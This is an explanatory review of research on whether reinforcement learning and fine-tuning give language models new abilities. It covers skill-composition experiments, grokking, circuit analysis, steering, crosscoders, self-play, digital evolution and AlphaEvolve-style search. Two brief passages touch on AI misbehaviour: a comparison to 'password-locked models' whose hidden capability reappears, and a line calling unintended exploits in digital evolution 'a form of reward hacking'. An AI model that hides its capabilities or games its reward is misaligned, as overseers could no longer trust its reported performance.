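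The poor result of rejection fine-tuning is surprising, since it used the same pairs. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It compares rejection fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an artificial symbol-rewriting task. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early but then levelled off, and the model produced many invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse. It can also make wrong solutions less likely, whereas rejection fine-tuning only discards them.

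Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice in combining string functions helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, although none of the reinforcement learning used Countdown. A model that had the same practice on strings but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

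### When training on the parts is not enough

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that training on parts and training on combinations gave different results. They trained three models on either single operations or sequences of operations, using standard operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Training on single operations led to little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved it on single operations.

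One reason they give is that an early error makes the later steps wrong too. A sequence also produces intermediate lists unlike those the model practised on, so the model is less accurate partway through a problem than on isolated operations. Yuan and colleagues' functions could cause the same problem, since some of them lengthen the string. But their error analysis suggests that this wasn't the main problem, because the model usually failed to follow the combination at all.

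Practice on single steps worked better in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, probably because its problems repeat the same operation, so the model doesn't have to work out which one comes next. In the experiments by He and colleagues, repeating one operation was also the easiest form of composition, though practice on single steps helped only slightly even there. The hardest form required the model to work on separate branches and merge the results. Even models that had practised whole problems of this kind did much worse as the problems grew.

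In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that conflicts more directly with that of Yuan and colleagues. They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic with scrambled symbols for the numbers, including how to calculate a result and how to solve for an unknown. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five such parts. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, and didn't improve at all otherwise.

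The size of the first step may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts. If Krishnamurthy's model never completed one of these chains, it was stuck in the same way as Qu's Qwen models. Repeating the arithmetic experiment but rewarding two-part chains first would test this.

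Training on pairs also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first supplies a value in the second. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69.4% accuracy on problems joined in threes after training on joined pairs, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

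### How much the model needs to know beforehand

Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch, with 100 million weights each, so they could control everything the models saw. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, not just the final answer.

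Further reinforcement learning on problems in the same range made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but not within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model occasionally solved, increased the number it could solve within 128 attempts. It also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved before. The researchers say useful training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", and report that the gains disappear if the problems are far too hard or already familiar. Experiments on digital organisms found a similar need for rewarded intermediate steps.

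They also measured how much exposure to a setting a model needs in pretraining for reinforcement learning to work there. The same calculation can be set in different places, such as a zoo with animals or a school with teachers. In pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting but only the shortest, with two operations, in another. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings at every length. If the second setting had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in that setting. With 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations.

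If the one per cent refers to tokens, it is still about 100 million of them, all on very simple problems in one setting. The threshold might be quite different for a larger model or a richer subject. The experiment does show that short examples were enough in the second setting, without any long solutions. Many of the model's correct solutions to longer problems had structures unlike those it had learned in the first setting.

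Developers can also add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that trains the model on worked solutions closer to the final task. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that, with the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Using most of the computation for reinforcement learning suited problems with 15 to 20 operations, while using a smaller share gave the best first-attempt results on problems with 11 to 14.

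### Problems with no correct samples

Reinforcement learning needs outside help with problems that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses a small number of solutions written by a teacher. The method first samples 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what the model can do. It then chooses ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly fails to solve, and fine-tunes the model on the teacher's solutions to these 20. Next, it applies ordinary reinforcement learning to a set of problems chosen to include enough that the model can sometimes solve. The whole cycle runs three times.

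The researchers tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, training with the curriculum raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

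The results varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning without a teacher outperformed the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks, and the Llama model's score on AIME 2025 did not change. Some starting scores are oddly low. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B solved 40%. If the test cut off long answers, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

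Even if the gains are real, they don't show that reinforcement learning found the missing methods by itself. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of reinforcement learning. Twenty solutions per round can't contain the answers to hundreds of test problems, but they can demonstrate habits, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, that help the model use what it already knows.

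### Combining skills without a recipe

In most of these experiments, the problem shows how to combine the parts. For example, f(g(x)) means applying g and then f. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, with problems that require the model to merge two skills rather than use one after the other.

In one example, a model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. To find it this way, the model has to treat polynomials as having factors in much the same sense as numbers do, which neither kind of training problem states.

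Reinforcement learning on the separate skills produced clear gains on harder problems of the same type, but only limited gains on problems that combined two skills. It produced little or no improvement on problems that required a different approach from the one learned in training. For instance, a model might practise counting words by listing cases, then be asked how many n-letter words can be made from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Counting all 3ⁿ words and subtracting the three that repeat a single letter is much easier than listing cases.

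Yuan and colleagues reply that OMEGA's training never rewarded combining skills, so its failure matches their own result with single functions. This explanation is reasonable, and He and colleagues' results support it. But Yuan and colleagues' model succeeded at applying functions in a stated order. It remains uncertain whether rewarding some merged skills would help a model merge others when the problem doesn't show how.

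Countdown is an intermediate case, because the player has to choose the order of operations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and produce trees of shapes they had not practised. They mastered balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deep, lopsided ones. Trees that branched mainly to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), remained harder than others of the same depth. Success therefore depended on the shape of the tree as well as its size.

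### Does a new combination count as a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues say that combining old abilities can produce new ones. They define a new skill as a strategy that systematically combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems. Such a skill is new in the sense that the earlier model could not carry out the whole strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prefer to say that reinforcement learning refines patterns the model already has, because every operation in the final solution was there before. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, just as the citrate-using bacteria had a new trait but no new gene function.

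Whether training added anything besides more reliable parts is still a factual question. If it didn't, a model's accuracy on the parts should predict its accuracy on the whole problem both before and after training, provided that testers measure the parts on the inputs that arise in the middle of a problem. If training added an ability to combine parts, the model should fall short of that prediction before training and come closer to it afterward. The improvement should also carry over to parts that the model never combined in training.

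By this test, the results in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* mostly suggest that training improved the component skills, at least for the Qwen models, where the prediction held both before and after training. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that training added an ability to combine skills, because accuracy on triples was near zero where accuracy on the parts predicted 73%, and training on pairs helped with functions outside the training group.

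However, the ability may be new only compared with the model at the end of the first stage. Nested functions are common in computer code, so the original Llama model had probably learned to follow them in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 116,000 examples, each with a single function, may have trained it to look for only one, and reinforcement learning may then have undone that habit. The transfer to Countdown doesn't rule this out, because a restored skill could transfer as well as a new one. Researchers could check by giving the original model nested functions with their code in the prompt. If it handled them well, the later training probably restored an ability rather than creating one.

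Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by controlling the pretraining too. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol rewrites, then rewarded only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single rewrites. Later, it began replacing several successive rewrites with one valid shortcut, or doing independent rewrites together, and it reused these shortcuts on other problems. Greater reliability at single rewrites would not by itself produce such shortcuts.

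The researchers found something similar in Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could produce compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a pattern that training had never required. These are the hardest of the composition results to explain as better execution of old steps. But the starting model occasionally produced such solutions, and in the symbol task the shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had organised the simple rewrites into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress.

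## Does training build new mechanisms inside a model or reuse old ones?

Training can produce the same output by activating an old mechanism or by building a new one. When Yuan and colleagues' model began to combine functions after reinforcement learning, no one could tell from its answers alone whether the skill was new or restored. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, try to settle such cases by examining the model's internals.

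When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called an activation. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as a question about the model's own feelings. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. In a knockout test, researchers ablate a component, which means they remove its contribution, often by fixing its output at zero or at its average.

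### An algorithm built from scratch

The clearest case of training that builds a new mechanism involves arithmetic on a circle, such as a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 gives 13. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

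The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out which algorithm the weights contained. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It adds the two angles using a standard identity from trigonometry,

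cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998, barely below the right one. The network uses five values of k, which the researchers call key frequencies, and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that comes close on one frequency usually does worse on the others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions significantly worse, while removing everything except the five improved them, reducing the loss by 70%.

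Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more, although its test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as training removed the weights that stored memorised answers.

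Nanda and colleagues attribute this sequence to weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks the weights. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar pressure.

Anyone tracking only test accuracy would have dated the ability thousands of passes too late. But the researchers could define their measures only because they already knew the finished algorithm, and they could not predict when a jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says this is typical of such measures. Biologists likewise recognised the importance of the *gltA* mutation only in hindsight.

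### What later work confirmed and revised

Later experiments found the same trigonometric method in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both grokking and the method in an image-generating model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, and researchers can cause or prevent it by changing the size of the initial weights. The survey also describes Varma and colleagues' explanation that a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. They used this explanation to predict "ungrokking", and then confirmed that a network with the general solution returns to memorising when trained further on much less data.

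Zhong and colleagues named the trigonometric method the "Clock" and discovered an alternative, the "Pizza", as Nguyen (2026) recounts in *The Discrete-Log Clock*. The two are easy to confuse. When *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted the Clock formula to artificial outputs from the Pizza method, the formula still accounted for 81% of their variation. A good fit to one mechanism therefore doesn't rule out another, so the paper needed further measurements to establish that its own networks used the Clock.

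Nguyen's work on multiplication illustrates the opposite mistake, in which a mechanism looks new because researchers have described it in unsuitable terms. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained to multiply on a circle used every frequency, while addition needs only a few. Nguyen attributes the difference to how they described the numbers. Replacing each number with its logarithm turns multiplication into addition, and the familiar pattern of a few frequencies reappears.

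Two recent papers suggest that less of the algorithm is new than Nanda and colleagues' account implies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using. But starting weights that favor a frequency are still far from a circuit that can add, so they don't meet the stricter test for a precursor.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained simple networks on so many wrong answers that they never learned to add and got only 0.40% of answers right. The units' weights still formed waves whose phases (positions along the number line) were related in the way an algorithm for addition requires. When the researchers built idealised networks from these phases, accuracy reached 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present.

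"Already present" here means present before the jump in accuracy, which agrees with Nanda and colleagues' timeline. Training still produced the phases. The researchers also supplied the idealised networks' regular structure, so the original networks contained much of the necessary information, but in a form they could not use. A network that groks still gains a working mechanism that it lacked at its random starting weights.

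### Old circuits after fine-tuning

A language model has far more to reuse than a network with random weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues pretrained small models on tasks that included counting the letter *a* in strings, then fine-tuned them to count the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting the *a*s and adding one. Models whose pretraining had included little counting of *b* used this shortcut.

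These models became much worse at counting *a*s when asked to, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and made the models worse at counting *b*s. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a "wrapper" around the old capability. They found wrappers most clearly when fine-tuning used small steps, as it usually does. Larger steps could change the underlying computation if the shortcut wasn't available.

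They also trained models to write short stories, then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. When the researchers then trained both models to write twists, 56% of the first model's stories had one after 30 steps, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. The first model's faster recovery suggests the earlier fine-tuning had hidden the ability without deleting it, as with the password-locked models. But these experiments tested whether fine-tuning removes old capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about whether it can add new ones.

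*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines a skill that improved with fine-tuning. Each prompt described objects in seven labelled boxes, and the model had to say what one box contained. The language model Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic unrelated to the boxes answered correctly 82% of the time.

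In the original model, the researchers traced the skill to 72 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. When they fixed every other head's output at its average, the model was 66% accurate. Isolating the same 72 heads in the arithmetic models gave 72% and 73% accuracy, better than the whole original model. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

The arithmetic models needed more heads to reach their full 82% accuracy. A new search in these models found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original ones. Like the original heads, the added ones found the position of the right object, passed it on or fetched the object. To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original model. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned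 models.

Fine-tuning had therefore added parts that did jobs the original model's parts already did, much as evolution can add a vertebra to a spine. But the original model already solved two-thirds of the problems, so it is unsurprising that the fine-tuned model still used its circuit. Evidence of reuse would be more informative for a task that the original model almost always failed.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) emphasizes change more, reporting that fine-tuning added and removed connections, mostly in the middle layers, "to form a new circuit", while the early layers changed little. The analysis kept only the 5% of connections that scored highest for influence on the output. A connection can enter that group by becoming somewhat stronger, so an "added" connection may have existed in the original model.

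### Steering a base model to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with "thinking" models, which are trained to work through problems at length. They tried to reproduce the effect of this training without changing the base model's weights.

The researchers first sorted the sentences in each thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They did this using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. For each kind of step, they then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.

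In the resulting hybrid, the base model generates the solution while the thinking model processes the same text. If both models predict the same next token, the program uses it. If they predict different tokens, the program uses the thinking model's activations to select which kind of step should come next, and adds the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

The researchers tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. Steering closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models for the four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with about 11% for the four trained by distillation. The fairest comparison is between three thinking models that started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy. The table gives their results on MATH500.

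| Thinking model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation adds or changes the steps themselves. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a distilled model outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both had. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a failure to steer could also mean their steering vectors were poor.

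Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support the successful result and show that both the content of the vectors and the choice of vector mattered. The full method closed about 77% of the gap in both pairs. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

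Even so, the program steered the base model often, on about 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs, or 50 to 120 interventions in a 1,000-token solution. Each intervention depended on activations in the thinking model, which had processed the whole solution so far. Some of the difficult reasoning may therefore have happened in the thinking model.

Successful steering also shows only that the base model's existing mechanisms can produce much of the improvement when steered. Reinforcement learning may have produced it differently, since the same trait can arise in several ways, as in Blount's replays. To test whether a thinking model depends on the same mechanisms, researchers could remove the corresponding patterns from its activations and check whether the improvement disappears.

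### Borrowing a few tokens

Researchers can also intervene on the text a model writes. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a trained model supplied the next token wherever its most likely choice differed from the base model's. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and the base model sampled the rest. The main tests used Qwen3-4B and 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Change to the base model | Correct answers per attempt |
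|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| *Trained model, for comparison* | 19.3% |

Borrowing tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the improvement. The later borrowed tokens added 5.2 percentage points, or another 56% of the improvement. The researchers didn't test the later tokens without the opening word, so part of that gain may depend on it.

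The trained model also writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, often before checking its work. Inserting the word by rule did not reproduce the benefit. The rule in the table, which forced "Wait" when the base model began a new section straight after a formula, cut accuracy by more than half. Inserting the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens lowered accuracy to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

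A pause such as "Wait" helps only when there is something to check. In one successful response, the base model had just added 404 and 405, and the borrowed "Wait" led it to check for double counting. Such words were also a small share of the borrowed tokens. The researchers examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model alone had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, about 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re".

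These results are compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, but they don't test it directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest borrowing only the reflective words from the trained model, at the places where it produces them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

Only a small share of the tokens are borrowed from the trained model, but that is about 250 tokens in a response of average length, and the trained model picked each one based on all the text before it. The experiment shows where in the text the improvement arises, but not whether the trained model picks those tokens with an old mechanism or a new one.

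With 256 attempts per problem, the borrowing hybrid solved 67.5% of problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the hybrid's success doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never reach.

### Features that appear in only one model

Crosscoders provide a more direct way to find new features, by comparing two models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, extending the sparse autoencoder to learn one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has a single strength for a given input, but a separate direction in each model's activations. If the direction for the base model shrinks to zero length, the standard method classifies the feature as unique to the fine-tuned model.

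Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this classification is often wrong. To keep the number of active features small, the standard crosscoder adds a penalty for each one, equal to

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is the feature's strength and the other two terms are the lengths of its directions in the base model and the fine-tuned chat model.

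The penalty causes two kinds of error. If a feature contributes only a little to the base model, the crosscoder may reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's base direction to zero, even though the feature is present in that model. The crosscoder may also split a shared concept into separate entries for the two models, which makes the chat model's entry look new. One shared entry adds f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖ to the penalty, and two separate entries add the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry.

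To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take each supposedly new feature and calculate the strength at which it best explains the base model's activations. They then divide this by the same value for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it equally. They calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reproduces and the part it misses, so that they can tell which of the two errors occurred.

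They applied this check to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had labelled as unique to the chat model failed. The researchers then trained a version called BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, about 100 per token on average. This limit makes duplicate entries wasteful. Most of the features that BatchTopK labelled as unique passed the check.

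They also tested whether the flagged features affect behaviour, by adding them to the base model's activations and then running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They ranked the candidate features from the BatchTopK crosscoder by how specific to the chat model they appeared. At the start of a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the predictions made from base activations and those made from chat activations, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. The same ranking did not identify the important features in the standard crosscoder.

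Many of the remaining features have a clear meaning. One responds when a user states something false, and others respond to different reasons for refusing a request. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?".

Even with the improved crosscoder, failing to find matching features in the base model is only weak evidence that training created these features. Minder and colleagues say the crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. They examined only the middle layer, so the base model might represent the same concept in another layer. The crosscoder also failed to reproduce a large part of what makes the chat model behave differently.

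Finding a matching feature in the original model doesn't rule out a new mechanism either, because training can connect old features in a new circuit. Researchers could measure how often the method errs by fine-tuning one copy of a model on an invented concept and training another to hide a concept the model already represents. A reliable method would label the invented concept as new and find the hidden one in both the original model and the copy trained to hide it.

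## Does search from scratch discover what no one knew?

The language models in these comparisons all learned from human-written text, so an apparently new skill might have had a precursor in that text. Some systems avoid this problem by starting with no human examples. Others use a language model but pass its suggestions to an outside program that tests them and keeps the best. Both kinds have produced results that nobody knew before, although people still choose the rules, the tests and usually the problem.

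### Self-play in chess

For any position, AlphaZero's network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. During training, the program explored 800 continuations before each move. It chose which branch to follow by adding a move's average result so far to a bonus of roughly

c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried the move, and c is a constant.

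Suppose the network gives a sound queen sacrifice a probability of 1%. With c equal to 1, the bonus for the untried sacrifice is 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.2 after 400, while the bonus for a favourite move shrinks as the search keeps trying it. The search therefore eventually tries the sacrifice. If the network rates the resulting positions highly, the search returns to the move more often, perhaps on 60% of its visits. Training then shifts the network's probability for the sacrifice from 1% towards 60%, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. The next search starts from the improved network.

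Qu's models learned nothing when every attempt failed. Self-play largely avoids this problem because both players start out equally weak, and even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, which gives them some wins to learn from.

AlphaZero's skill was new relative to its random starting network, but it could only find things that the rules of chess allow. The network has 4,672 outputs for moves, and training changed only the probabilities the network assigned to them. The rules also determine which positions are winning, whether or not anyone has worked them out.

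### Digital organisms and the hardest function

Lenski, whose bacteria evolved to use citrate, has also studied evolution in software. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate at random and compete for processing time. Each program has a genome built from 26 kinds of instruction. The ancestor's genome was 50 instructions long, and it could copy itself but do nothing else useful.

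An organism ran faster if it also performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The easiest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. An organism needed at least five NANDs to perform EQU.

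| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU, with one or two simpler functions unrewarded | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered every way of leaving one or two simpler functions unrewarded, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. So no particular simpler function was necessary, but some of them had to be rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genomes on average than those rewarded for everything (21.5 million against 12.2 million), so a lack of trials does not explain their failure.

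The software kept a record of every ancestor, so this history has no gaps like the one that misled biologists about the turtle shell. In one population's winning lineage, EQU appeared the 111th time an offspring differed from its parent, as the result of a single mutation. The researchers disabled the organism's 60 instructions one at a time and found that EQU depended on 35 of them, 22 of which also served simpler functions.

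The mutation just before it, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome. But when the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, EQU disappeared. This potentiating step survived by luck, unlike the *gltA* mutation in the bacteria, which spread because it was useful at the time.

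EQU therefore looks sudden when an observer compares parent and offspring, but looks like a combination of simpler functions when the observer follows the whole lineage. In all 23 populations, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions.

Knockout tests, which disable one instruction at a time, can miss instructions that matter. In one genome, EQU seemed to need only 17 instructions, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program the researchers could write by hand. The tests had missed some because the genome contained partial backups. Neural networks can contain backups too.

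Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the result by rewarding the intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful, and that EQU never evolved when those steps weren't rewarded. That is a good defence of the theory, but it limits what the experiment shows about discovery, because the researchers chose EQU and the intermediate steps in advance and evolution supplied only the programs that performed them. Digital evolution has also produced exploits its designers never intended, a form of reward hacking.

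### Language models as a source of mutations

Most mutations in Avida are harmful or have no effect. A language model can propose better changes to a program because it has learned from a lot of working code. Google DeepMind used this idea in FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. Its best-known result concerns cap sets.

There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of three in every position. A cap set is a collection of these lists that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. The largest one known had 496 lists until FunSearch found one with 512.

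Checking the result is easy. For any two lists, exactly one other list completes the line, so a program only has to go through the 130,816 pairs in the collection and confirm that the third list is never in it. Finding the collection is much harder, because there are far too many possible collections to try them all.

The researchers wrote a short program that takes the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They left open only the function that sets the priorities, and began with a version that gave every list the same priority.

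- The language model read earlier priority functions that had scored well and wrote new ones.
- The evaluator ran each new function and measured the cap set it produced.
- The selection loop stored the working functions in separate groups, chose which to show the model next, and periodically replaced the weakest groups with offshoots of better ones.

The model therefore wrote the code that produced the record, while the loop determined which earlier code the model built on. The evaluator could verify a cap set of size 512 but could not generate one.

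AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, can change whole programs as well as single functions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same division between a model that "mutates" the better programs and an evaluator that scores them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. Selection also depends on traits such as program length, which keeps the population varied.

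Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, tested how much the loop contributed by removing it and giving the model the same starting program every time. Repeated sampling from the model produced worse results than the full system on both tasks they tried.

People contribute more than this division of labour suggests. They write the problem statement, the first program and usually the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring methods that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of the discovery therefore happens while people work out what to ask for.

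Results from open-source successors suggest that the method doesn't depend on DeepMind's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks, and beating two other open systems on six of nine problems with equal budgets. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less controlled because it relies on published scores.

### Open problems in mathematics

A cap set is easy to score because a larger one is better. Most mathematical questions need a proof, and a partial proof has no obvious score. Researchers increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

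Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none.

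One of Astra's successes was a counterexample to problem 74, which took 15 hours and cost $218. People supplied the question and its formal statement, and the model found the counterexample and wrote the proof. The checker could only accept or reject the proof. The model could revise its work until the budget ran out, but unlike in AlphaEvolve, no outside loop generated new attempts from old ones.

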